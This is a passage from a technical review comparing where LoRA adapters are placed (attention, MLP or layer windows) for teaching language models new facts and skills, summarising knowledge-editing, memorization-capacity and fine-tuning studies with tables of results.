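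Two checks suggest that the items are valid. GPT-4o-mini chose the true sentence 99.56% of the time when given the source paragraph, so few items are ambiguous. Pretrained models scored close to chance without the paragraph, so the wording provides little clue to the answer.

On this test, the MLP adapters consistently scored higher than attention adapters of the same size. Zibakhsh and colleagues add that perplexity alone would not have distinguished the two placements. They show the gap in scores in a graph without stating its size, and they do not claim that it holds for other models. The test compares two given sentences, so a model that ranks the true one higher may still write something else when asked an open question.

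Tan and colleagues' capacity measurements at a fixed parameter count support the same conclusion. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the MLP lead comes only from larger adapters.

### When attention adapters keep up

The lead is not universal. Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, updated three models with real-world changes, such as new heads of government and head coaches. They compared methods on 1,388 changed facts. They trained on questions and answers, then measured reliability by asking the model to complete a sentence with the new fact, and generalization by asking reworded questions.

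| Model | Adapters on | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Attention | 43.73% | 45.03% |
| LLaMA-7B | MLP | 98.78% | 96.97% |
| Falcon-7B | Attention | 98.91% | 93.65% |
| Falcon-7B | MLP | 98.92% | 96.03% |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 99.20% | 96.25% |
| Mistral-7B | MLP | 99.13% | 97.98% |

On the two models other than LLaMA-7B, attention and MLP adapters tie on reliability, and the MLP adapters score about two points higher on reworded questions. Only the LLaMA-7B results could suggest that attention cannot store facts well.

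On LLaMA-7B, the attention adapter had 34 million parameters and the MLP adapter had 46 million. This difference can hardly explain a gap of 55 points, because the attention adapter had more than 24,000 parameters per fact, and attention adapters on two other models of about the same size learned nearly all of the facts. A bad training run seems a more likely cause than a limit on what attention can store, though Ge and colleagues did not test this.

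Full fine-tuning of single layers gives even stronger evidence that attention can take in new facts. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained the original weights without LoRA, one location at a time. For each layer, they separately trained the whole layer, all of attention, the whole MLP, the up matrix and the down matrix. LLaMA3-8B has 32 layers, so it required 160 training runs, each with the same 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. They repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

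Training nearly any module in any layer, including attention, brought the edits close to 100% success, although the larger modules had occasional drops at particular layers. W_down was the most reliable. This design has no low-rank limit, and one attention layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 42 million weights, or 42,000 for each of the 1,000 edits. The results show that attention can hold 1,000 facts when all of its weights can change, but they don't show how efficiently attention and MLPs compare when there are few trainable parameters.

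A shortage of parameters doesn't seem to fully explain the MLP adapters' lead in the phone-book results. At rank 64, the attention adapter that Back and colleagues trained had 54.5 million parameters, and their largest phone books, at 20,000 tokens, held only several hundred numbers. The attention adapter therefore had more than 50,000 parameters for each number, yet the MLP adapters still did better. Random digits may be harder to learn than the name of a new coach, but part of the lead is probably due to how easily each kind of adapter trains within a fixed number of steps.

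Training details unrelated to placement can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ZsRE edits using AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes rank among matrices during training, and varied only the order in which the model saw them. The model retained 3.8% of the edits when it trained on each one to completion before moving to the next, and 90.5% when it cycled through the whole set repeatedly. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) reports that formatting prompts with a fine-tuned model's chat template raised its score on one editing measure from 43.22% to 71.34%. Both gains are larger than many of the reported differences between attention and MLP adapters.

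### When the prompt already contains the fact

One recent experiment seems to contradict the MLP advantage. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, compared adapter placements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 CounterFact edits, rank 8 and 500 training steps. Adapters on the query and value matrices performed best, and adapters on the MLPs performed worst despite having four times as many parameters.

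| Adapters on | Parameters | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.31 million | 0.8013 | 0.6269 |
| Query and value | 3.41 million | 0.8033 | 0.6319 |
| All attention | 6.82 million | 0.8028 | 0.6306 |
| All MLP | 14.16 million | 0.8010 | 0.6263 |
| All modules | 20.97 million | 0.8020 | 0.6288 |

The test set had 4,000 prompts: 800 that stated the edited fact directly, 1,600 paraphrases, and 1,600 about other facts that should have stayed the same. All five placements scored the same on the direct prompts (0.9975) and on the prompts about other facts (0.8775). They differed only on the paraphrases, where the best and worst placements were nine prompts apart out of 1,600, so the result is closer to a tie than to a win for attention.

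The tie arose because the model could usually read the answer from its prompt. Zhang and Huang's system keeps its edits in an external memory. When a new prompt seems relevant, the system looks up the matching edit and inserts a sentence stating the new fact. With this text and no adapter, the frozen model got 98.5% of the direct prompts right. With the full method's adapters and no text, it got 10.25% right, against roughly 8% for the unmodified model, so the adapters had barely installed the edits.

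Zhang and Huang say they did not expect the adapter to store every edit by itself. They intended it to help the model use the retrieved sentence without changing other facts. An adapter is also less likely to memorize an answer that appears in its training prompts. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* tested this by adding the source passage to the training prompts. With no document at test time, the resulting adapters scored about 0.11 to 0.13, while adapters trained on the questions and answers alone scored 0.19 to 0.26.

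The sweep does not really conflict with the CounterFact results of Back and colleagues. Both studies compare the probabilities of the new and old objects. The main differences are that Back and colleagues trained their adapters for 1,500 steps instead of 500, and that those adapters had to supply the fact without help from the prompt. Zhang and Huang did not repeat the test without memory for each placement, so MLP layers could have a storage advantage in their setup that the scores do not show.

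### Input and output matrices within the MLP

An adapter on "the MLP" usually covers all three of its matrices, so training can install a fact in two ways. It can update W_down to change the layer's output for a given pattern of hidden activations. It can also update W_gate or W_up to activate hidden units whose outputs already favor the new answer.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Study on Updating Key-Value Memories in Transformer Feed-forward Layers*, compared training the MLP's input matrix with training its output matrix on GPT-J and GPT2-XL, older models whose MLPs have one of each. They trained the full matrix by gradient descent, without LoRA. For single CounterFact edits on GPT-J, both approaches succeeded every time and transferred to paraphrases about equally well, at 98.44% for the input matrix and 98.18% for the output matrix. The approaches differed much more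 in specificity, which measures whether unrelated prompts keep their old answers. Input-matrix edits scored 28.89% and output-matrix edits scored 6.04%.

With ten simultaneous edits on GPT2-XL, input-side edits scored higher than output-side edits on both paraphrases (57.14% against 45.50%) and specificity (73.48% against 66.74%). But with one CounterFact edit on the same model, output-side edits had slightly better specificity (68.33% against 66.16%).

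Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing when a model uses its knowledge is easier than changing the knowledge itself. Another possible reason is that a rank-one change to the output matrix affects other prompts to the extent that their activations overlap with those of the edited prompt. But even the better GPT-J edit damaged most of the unrelated answers, which suggests that training changed the weights much too strongly. The attention and MLP edits used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap between them.

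Yang and colleagues' later experiments did not reproduce this preference. When they made 1,000 edits at once to newer models, W_down was the most reliable module to train, and training either W_up or W_down preserved general abilities better than training larger modules. They chose to train W_down in a single layer for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a whole layer for Mistral-7B. They did not test W_gate separately. They measured side effects with mathematics, general-knowledge and translation benchmarks, whereas Qiu and colleagues checked individual unrelated prompts, so the two groups may have measured different kinds of damage.

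Qiu and colleagues compared LoRA adapters on the gate, up and down matrices of Llama2-7B, but they tested instruction-following and a mixture of other tasks rather than new facts. There appears to be no published comparison of the three on facts, so the best way to use a small adapter inside the MLP is still unknown.

### Query-key against value-output adapters

The routing hypothesis predicts the clearest difference within the attention layer, between the query-key matrices, which only route information, and the value-output matrices, which can also store it. An adapter on all four matrices combines the two functions, so its score doesn't test routing alone. A more direct test would install the same facts once through query-key adapters and once through value-output adapters, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

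None of the closest results compares query-key adapters with value adapters on recall of new facts. Hu and colleagues compared two pairs of matrices on GPT-3, W_Q plus W_V and W_Q plus W_K, but both pairs include W_Q, and neither task tests this recall. The first pair did better on database queries, but both scored 91.3% on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Zhang and Huang did use facts and had an adapter on W_V alone, but their retrieved text supplied the answers and they had no query-key adapter for comparison. In their attention runs, Yang and colleagues changed all four matrices together.

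Researchers often choose a placement by convention or by appeal to the hypothesis that feed-forward layers store knowledge. In *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) trained one adapter for each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. They put these knowledge adapters on the MLPs and their task adapters on attention, citing earlier work that locates knowledge in feed-forward layers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead installed each new fact through rank-20 adapters on W_Q and W_V. Neither study tests the hypothesis, because neither compares placements using the same facts.

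Llama-3.1-8B would suit the missing comparison between query-key and value-output adapters, because at any given rank the two pairs have the same number of parameters. Comparing them at equal rank would therefore also compare them at equal size, although each pair might still need its own learning rate. Invented phone numbers would make good test material, since the frozen model has no stored answer for a query-key adapter to select. If query-key adapters learned the numbers anyway, they would have to be producing them by rerouting information through frozen weights.

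The same experiment could also help explain why the MLP adapter does better. A value-output adapter at rank 54 has the same number of parameters as a rank-13 MLP adapter or a rank-27 adapter on all of attention. If the value-output adapter matched the MLP adapter and both beat the full attention adapter, then full attention probably does worse because half of its parameters go to queries and keys. If the value-output adapter still did much worse than the MLP adapter, the advantage would more likely come from the MLP itself, perhaps from the nonlinearity that keeps similar subjects apart.

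The published comparisons differ in more than placement, as their designs show:

| Study | Model and material | What changed | Controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; invented phone numbers and CounterFact | LoRA on attention or MLPs | Equal rank; same training settings for both | MLP ahead in every setting; some low-rank runs unreliable |
| *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* | Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; stories and patient records | DoRA on attention, MLPs or both | Same training data; learning rate chosen with MLP adapters | MLP about equal to both together; attention behind by 0.02 to 0.09 |
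| Zibakhsh and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B; WikiText2 | LoRA on attention or MLPs | Equal parameter budgets | MLP ahead on KR-Test |
| Ge and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B; 1,388 real updates | LoRA on attention or MLPs | Same facts; 34 million against 46 million parameters on LLaMA-7B | MLP far ahead on LLaMA-7B; near ties in reliability on the others |
| Yang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B; 1,000 ZsRE edits | All weights of one module in one layer | Same edits; modules of different sizes | Nearly every location succeeds; W_down most dependable |
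| Zhang and Huang | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; 1,000 CounterFact edits | LoRA on five sets of matrices | Equal rank; retrieved text states the fact | Practically a tie |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-J and GPT2-XL; one or ten edits | Full input or output matrix of the MLP | Same optimizer settings | Input side usually better on paraphrases or specificity |

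## Whether the MLP advantage is specific to facts

MLP adapters usually install facts better than attention adapters do, but this does not by itself show that facts are stored in MLP layers. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* draws roughly that conclusion from the near tie between its MLP-only and all-linear adapters.

If MLP adapters outperform attention adapters by a similar margin on material without facts, their advantage on facts probably has a general cause, such as being able to hold more information of any kind or being easier to train. Researchers have compared placements on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorize, and on skills such as solving mathematics problems, where memorizing the training examples helps much less.

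### How to count memorized bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Tan and colleagues later applied to adapters. The method relies on the fact that a compression program can use a language model's predictions to encode a sequence x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives x. Better predictions therefore produce shorter codes.

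A short code for ordinary text doesn't show whether the model memorized the text or worked it out. A model may predict the value of 2¹⁰⁰ well because it saw the number in training or because it can multiply. Random tokens remove this ambiguity because a model can learn nothing about them except the sequences themselves.

Each sequence in the experiments of Tan and colleagues has 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. One token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so the sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has never seen the sequence needs at least that many on average. The memorized bits are whatever the trained model saves:

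m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)), where ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A sequence that the model can encode in 500 bits therefore counts as 204 memorized bits. Tan and colleagues add up the memorized bits over the whole training set, repeat the experiment with sets of different sizes, and divide the largest total by the number of trainable parameters. As a check, they score 1,024 random sequences that the adapter has never seen, which come out at less than a quarter of a memorized bit each.

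The cutoff at zero affects some of the results below. A pretrained model has learned to predict text, so it assigns very low probability to random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, 364 more than uniform guessing. An adapter that reduces this to 710 bits has changed the model a great deal, but it still scores zero because uniform guessing needs only 704.

Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models trained from scratch hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 when they trained every weight of their 2.2-million-parameter model, which is close enough to the earlier figures to suggest that their procedure works.

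### Random tokens in adapters of equal size

Tan and colleagues then froze the same small model, which they had pretrained on Wikipedia text, and trained adapters of about 37,000 parameters at three placements. They measured memorized bits per parameter after 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 training steps.

| Adapters on | Rank | Parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
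| Attention | 8 | 36,864 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Attention and MLP | 3 | 36,864 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| MLP | 5 | 38,400 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| MLP ÷ attention | | | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.51 |

After the longest training on random tokens, the MLP adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the attention adapter 2.03. The MLP adapter led with all three random seeds and at every training length. Random tokens have no subjects, relations or meanings, so this lead can't come from MLP layers being especially suited to storing facts.

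The attention adapter had the higher rank, which probably helped it. Among adapters on all layers, storage per parameter rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16.

The last row of the table shows that short experiments can overstate the MLP adapter's advantage. It stored nearly twice as much as the attention adapter after 16,000 steps, but only about 50% more after 256,000, so part of the early gap was a difference in speed. Over the final doubling of training, the attention adapter gained 6 to 7%, against 2 to 4% for the MLP adapter. If both continued at those rates, the attention adapter would need roughly a dozen more doublings to catch up, or about a billion steps. Growth was slowing for both, so some of the gap looks permanent, at least with this way of training.

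The gap is much larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 16,000 steps, a rank-1 MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter, more than four times the 0.53 stored by a rank-3 attention adapter of about the same size. This result deserves less weight than the one on the small model, because training problems may have lowered the attention adapter's score. When Tan and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the MLP adapter reached 2.29 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored nothing. On one dataset, the attention adapter trained at the higher rate held 21% of the available bits, about 177,000, after 4,000 steps and none after 8,000. It had the capacity to store those bits, so it must have lost them because of a problem with training.

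The scoring rule makes this worse, because an adapter that learns slowly can spend most of a short run removing the extra 364 bits per sequence, and none of that progress counts toward its score. Tan and colleagues say that a different optimizer setting might narrow the gap on Qwen.

### What pretraining adds

Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a copy of the small model with random weights, so its MLPs had learned nothing. This tested whether MLPs store random tokens well because pretraining has already organized them as a memory for facts, which the adapter then uses.

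The first result was misleading. A rank-16 adapter on all layers stored 0.71 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.80 on the pretrained one, as if adapters needed pretrained features to store information. The actual obstacle was the scale of the output. In the random model, the highest score any token could get was about 3.8, with the other 2,047 tokens near zero. Its probability could therefore never exceed

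e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 0.02

A token with a probability of 2% still has a loss of about 5.5 bits, so half of the 11 bits remained as loss no matter what the adapter learned. Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplies all the scores. Storage on the random model jumped to 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the 2.96 that the pretrained model reached with the same addition.

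With the output scale trainable, they repeated the placement comparison on the random model for 64,000 steps. The attention adapter stored 2.30 bits per parameter, 31% more than on the pretrained model. The other adapters, including the one on the MLPs, gained only 2 to 7%, which puts the MLP adapter at about 3.0. The ratios after the same amount of training are

pretrained model: 2.89 / 1.75 ≈ 1.65

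random model: 3.0 / 2.30 ≈ 1.3

An MLP adapter stores about 30% more than an attention adapter in an untrained network. Pretraining roughly doubles this lead, to 65%, by reducing how much the attention adapter stores, without increasing how much the MLP adapter stores.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the pretrained figures come from runs without the trainable output scale. Adding it to the pretrained model changed the readings by between −0.5% and +9.6%. Even if it raised the attention adapter's reading by 9.6% and lowered the MLP adapter's by 0.5%, the pretrained ratio would still be about 1.5. The random model's ratio is approximate because its runs used a single seed.

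Tan and colleagues suggest that an adapter can store slightly less in a pretrained model because it must first override the model's confident predictions. They do not explain why this would affect attention adapters so much more than the others.

*Memorization for Good* (2023) seems to contradict the LoRA experiments about pretraining. A pretrained GPT-2 with only 1,000 free parameters memorized random messages, and a randomly initialized GPT-2 could not do so efficiently. But those parameters moved the model's weights along random directions, and the study measured how quickly the model learned a message. A randomly initialized network can learn more slowly and still have as much capacity. Its output scale may also have held it back, as it did in the LoRA experiments.

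### Why random tokens resemble facts

Tan and colleagues attribute the gap to how directly each adapter's update affects the prediction. An MLP adapter changes the residual stream directly at the position where the model makes its prediction, while an attention adapter has to act through the attention weights and averages over earlier positions.

To memorize a random sequence, the model has to respond to a combination of two tokens. One of the MLP adapter's training sets had 872 sequences, or about 56,000 tokens. Any given token appears in it about 27 times, so the current token alone leaves about 27 candidates for the next one. The current and previous tokens together nearly always determine the next one, because there are 4.2 million possible pairs. Recalling a fact also requires combining two things, the subject and the relation, and an MLP does this more easily than a single attention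 head does.

The results with random tokens show that the MLP advantage doesn't depend on factual content. But MLP layers may still be particularly good at looking things up, including facts.

### Facts in models without MLP layers

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of random tokens, and trained whole models from scratch instead of adapters. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and a work city determined by the employer. These attributes carry about 47 bits per person. GPT-2-style models across a wide range of shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording.

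Models with every MLP layer removed still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact. With only 100 exposures, the standard model stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLPs cut that capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Making the MLPs much smaller had almost no effect.

In these models, MLP layers sped up the learning of facts, but a transformer with only attention layers stored as much per parameter as one with MLP layers once it had seen each fact often enough. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that MLP layers are unlikely to be the only place where an ordinary model stores knowledge. They also found that learning speed depends on the MLP's design. The gated MLPs used in Llama and Mistral models learn more slowly than the plainer kind in GPT-2, with about 1.3 times less capacity at 100 exposures.

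Adapters behaved differently. Over 256,000 steps with batches of 512, training repeated each of the MLP adapter's 872 sequences about 150,000 times. The attention adapter trained for just as long and still finished a third behind, so lack of repetition can't be the whole explanation for adapters. One important difference is that Allen-Zhu and Li trained every weight together, so the rest of the model could adjust to the way attention stored the facts, whereas an attention adapter makes a low-rank update to an otherwise fixed network.

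### Instructions, reasoning and reinforcement learning

Training on skills can test whether the MLP advantage is specific to facts, because skills depend much less on looking up stored information. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA placements on Llama-3.1-8B using the kind of data that companies use to turn a base model into an assistant. The lab searched for the best learning rate in every condition, which few of the experiments on facts did.

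Attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, despite having about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results. The researchers found the same ranking on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The ranking also held on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs.

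*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* interprets this same pattern as a sign of factual memory. If the pattern also appears when a model learns to follow instructions or solve equations, it can't be good evidence of factual memory in particular.

Instruction data contains some facts, and a model can memorize parts of it. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test, because the model learns from its own attempts and a reward for each one. In the mathematics experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Thinking Machines Lab counts each right-or-wrong reward as one bit, for a total of about 320,000 bits over the whole run.

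An attention adapter has ample room for that. Even at rank 1, it has 851,968 parameters on this model. If it stored only 0.53 bits per parameter, the poor result for attention on Qwen2.5-0.5B, it could still hold about 450,000 bits. Lack of space therefore can't explain why attention-only adapters did worse in reinforcement learning.

Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stores very little about its training examples. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The two reached about the same accuracy. After the scores of control adapters were subtracted, the supervised adapter held about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapter held about 57. In a second task, they planted secrets in the data, such as a two-digit code belonging to an invented user.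 Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in those codes. GRPO stored none, mostly because the model rarely guessed the right code and so rarely got a reward.

MLP adapters keep their advantage even in a kind of training that installs almost no facts. In that kind of training, at least, the advantage must come from how easily the adapter learns.

Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible reason. Early in training, how much learning from example j changes the prediction for example i depends on the dot product of their gradients, g_i · g_j. This product is a sum over the trainable weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute the most. In a Llama-3.1-8B block, about 81% of the weights are in the MLP. If every weight contributed equally, training only the attention layers would keep about a fifth of the sum. By this reasoning, LoRA should learn like full fine-tuning only if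 the adapters cover the MLPs.

This argument applies to any training data. It also implies that the MLP advantage should grow with the share of weights in the MLPs, a prediction that experiments could disprove.

### What full fine-tuning changes

In an older experiment, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned every weight of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of computer code, with no restriction on how the weights could change. The researchers subtracted the original weights from the new ones and counted the independent directions needed to account for 90% of each matrix's change. The changes to the MLP matrices took more directions than those to the attention matrices. Even at the earliest checkpoint, the changes took 10 to 100 times more directions than a typical LoRA adapter has.

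In a separate LoRA experiment on programming exercises, MLP adapters beat attention adapters of the same rank, and most of the improvement from adapting all layers came from the MLPs. Biderman and colleagues say this may show that LoRA learns mainly in MLP blocks, at least for their data. Their MLP adapters were larger, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the parameter-matched one. But both results come from code, and they suggest that training changes MLPs more broadly, even when the goal is to teach a skill rather than facts.

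The broad change that full fine-tuning makes to the weights may not be necessary. Biderman and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix changes it across a similar spread of directions as full fine-tuning does.

*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), by contrast, suggests that low-rank updates are enough for most MLP matrices in its setting, while attention matrices in the later layers lose more from being restricted to low rank. Its method ranks a model's matrices to decide which to train in full and which to give LoRA adapters. It selected mostly later-layer attention matrices for full training and left most of the MLP matrices with LoRA.

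If that holds more widely, LoRA itself causes some of the attention deficit. This would fit two results from training without a rank limit. Yang and colleagues got close to 100% success on 1,000 edits when they trained all the weights of a single attention layer, and Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of capacity in attention-only models after enough exposures. But in the experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, attention didn't catch up even at rank 256, which is high for LoRA, and that weakens this explanation.

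### Differences within attention

"Attention" and "MLP" may also be the wrong groups to compare. The original LoRA paper found large differences between attention matrices on tasks that involve no new facts. With a fixed budget of 18 million trainable parameters, adapting only W_Q in GPT-3 gave 70.4% accuracy on WikiSQL, while adapting W_Q and W_V together, or all four attention matrices, gave 73.7%.

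Raising the rank of an adapter on W_Q alone from 1 to 64 improved accuracy only from 68.8% to 70.0%, while adding a rank-1 adapter on W_V to the rank-1 adapter on W_Q improved it to 73.4%. Hu and colleagues also report that putting the whole budget into W_K gave poor results. A value matrix can therefore be a better target than a query matrix even when there is no fact to store, and a future comparison of query-key and value-output adapters on facts would have to account for this.

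Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, choose matrices with a score instead of by group. For a weight matrix W and an input z, they compute

‖Wz‖ / ‖Wz̃‖

where z̃ is a random vector of the same length as z. A score well above 1 means that training has already aligned the matrix with inputs like these, and a score near 1 means that it hasn't. PLoP puts adapters on the types of matrix with the lowest scores, on the theory that these have the most left to learn. In Llama-3.2-1B, the query and key matrices score between 2 and 3 and most of the others score about 1.

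The selected matrices change with the model and the task, and they usually cut across the two groups. PLoP picked the value, output and up matrices for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the value, output and down matrices for Llama-3.2-1B. For Qwen3-1.7B, Hayou and colleagues compared placements after reinforcement learning on mathematics, testing on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems:

| Adapters on | Parameters | GSM8K accuracy |
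|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.50% |
| Query, key, value | 7.17 million | 72.13% |
| Value, output, down | 6.88 million | 74.52% |
| All MLP | 11.01 million | 73.61% |
| Value, output, down | 10.75 million | 75.03% |

The full GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the sampling error of each score is a little over one percentage point. PLoP's lead over the MLP placement is about that size and could be due to chance. Supervised training on the same model showed a clearer gap between attention and MLP adapters. Query, key and value adapters scored 69.5% and MLP adapters scored 75.0%, though the attention adapters had less than half as many parameters.

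In that supervised experiment, the reverse of PLoP's choice (adapters on the query, key and gate matrices) scored 74.6%, surprisingly close to the 75.2% for PLoP's choice with the same number of parameters. Including at least one MLP matrix seems to have mattered more than which one. Hayou and colleagues did not test value and output adapters without any MLP matrix, so their results don't show whether attention adapters would match MLP adapters if the query and key matrices were left out.

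### Hybrid models in which attention did better

The clearest exceptions come from hybrid models, which replace or supplement some attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Where Should LoRA Go?*, trained rank-16 adapters on 2,000 GSM8K problems in two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates between recurrent and attention layers, and Falcon-H1-0.5B runs the two side by side in every block.

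| Model | Adapters on | Parameters | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | None | | 29.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Attention | 1.08 million | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MLP | 5.31 million | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Attention and MLP | 6.39 million | 14.8% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | None | | 38.3% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention | 2.21 million | 55.5% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | MLP | 5.31 million | 50.8% |
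| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention and MLP | 7.52 million | 49.2% |

Attention adapters scored higher than MLP adapters in both models, with less than half as many parameters. But the margins were small. Borobia and colleagues tested on at most 256 problems, so attention adapters led by no more than four problems on Qwen and twelve on Falcon. They also used one random seed and the same learning rate for every placement.

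The strangest result in the table is Qwen's 14.8% with attention and MLP adapters combined, which is much worse than the original model even though each kind of adapter helped on its own. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the two sets of updates change the layers around the frozen recurrent layers in incompatible ways. They call the effect structural because the combination also did badly after training on code and on general conversation. But after training on conversation, MLP adapters alone did nearly as badly (14.5%, against 13.7% for the combination), so that result isn't evidence of a conflict between the two. A learning rate that suits one placement and not another could produce numbers like these.

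If the share of weights were all that mattered, MLP adapters should have won easily in Qwen3.5-0.8B, where attention makes up only 4.4% of the parameters and the MLPs 26.2%. Even a tie would mean that something else matters too, at least in hybrids.

### How much is left for facts

Limited storage can't explain the MLP adapter's lead on the phone book that Back and colleagues used. A random ten-digit number carries about 33 bits, so even a thousand of them carry only about 33,000. At rank 8, the smallest rank they tried, an attention adapter has 6.8 million parameters. Even at the low rate of 0.53 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 million bits, about a hundred times what the phone book needs.

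Training time is a much better candidate. Each run covered only 12,000 training examples. If the largest phone book had 600 entries and each example was one entry, the model saw each number about 20 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies, models without MLPs were still well behind at 100 exposures and had caught up by 1,000. An adapter may need a quite different number of exposures from a model trained from scratch, but the phone-book test stopped early enough that a difference in learning speed could have decided the result.

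The measured advantages also show no sign of an extra benefit for facts. The MLP adapter's lead fell from 1.9 times to 1.5 times as training continued on random tokens, and from more than 1.5 times to nothing on biographies. These results come from different kinds of experiment, so they don't prove that the advantage is the same for facts as for everything else. But general effects are large enough to account for all of it, so showing that MLP adapters win because MLP layers store facts would require evidence of a difference beyond those effects.

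A direct test would train the same two adapters on phone numbers paired with names and with random strings, tuning the learning rate separately for each. If the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as many numbers as the attention adapter with random strings but 3 times as many with names, the extra factor of two would need an explanation that involves people, not just memory. No such experiment appears to have been published.

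Random strings can't test whether the model still gives the right answer when someone rewords the question, which matters for facts. Ge and colleagues found that MLP adapters had a lead of about two points on reworded questions on Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. That lead is small and comes from a single study, but a count of stored bits would miss this kind of difference.

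## Early, middle and late layers

Most of the adapters compared so far were in every layer. An experimenter can also keep the matrix types the same and vary only which layers get adapters. Two studies did this on Llama-3.1-8B with facts the model had to learn, and they got opposite results.

### Late layers ahead on invented facts

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) built a benchmark for five kinds of learning: word meanings, facts, rules of behavior, causal rules and step-by-step procedures. Each kind has 25 items. A typical fact is that the capital of Norvessa, an invented country, is Lumo.

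Each adapter received three scores. Acquisition is the average accuracy on direct questions ("What is the capital of Norvessa?") and paraphrases, in wordings that did not appear in training. Transfer is accuracy on questions that differ more from the training examples, such as "Which city is Norvessa governed from?" Boundedness is accuracy on similar prompts where the learned answer would be wrong. For example, the model should answer "no" to "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?"

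The adapters had rank 8 and covered either all 32 layers or a window of eight early, middle or late layers. With eight training examples per fact, the averages over three random seeds were:

| Adapters in | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| 8 early layers | 32.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| 8 middle layers | 38.0% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| 8 late layers | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |

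Late adapters beat early ones by 19.7 points on acquisition and 42.7 on transfer, but adapting all layers was best on both. The early adapters hardly transferred, scoring close to the 15.3% that the untrained model got on the transfer questions.

Boundedness is harder to interpret because a model can't misapply a fact it hasn't learned. The untrained model scored 99.3%. In a preliminary run with two training examples per fact, the all-layer adapter answered only about a third of the direct questions correctly, but its boundedness had dropped to 29.3%. Boundedness stayed near 30% as acquisition rose to 90%. Training may therefore have damaged the model's ability to answer "no" in this format before the model learned most of the facts.

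The all-layer adapter had four times as many parameters as each window, so Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two controls with equal parameter counts. They raised the rank in each window to 32 in one control and lowered the all-layer rank to 2 in the other.

| Control | Adapters in | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger windows | All layers, rank 8 | 88.3% | 82.9% |
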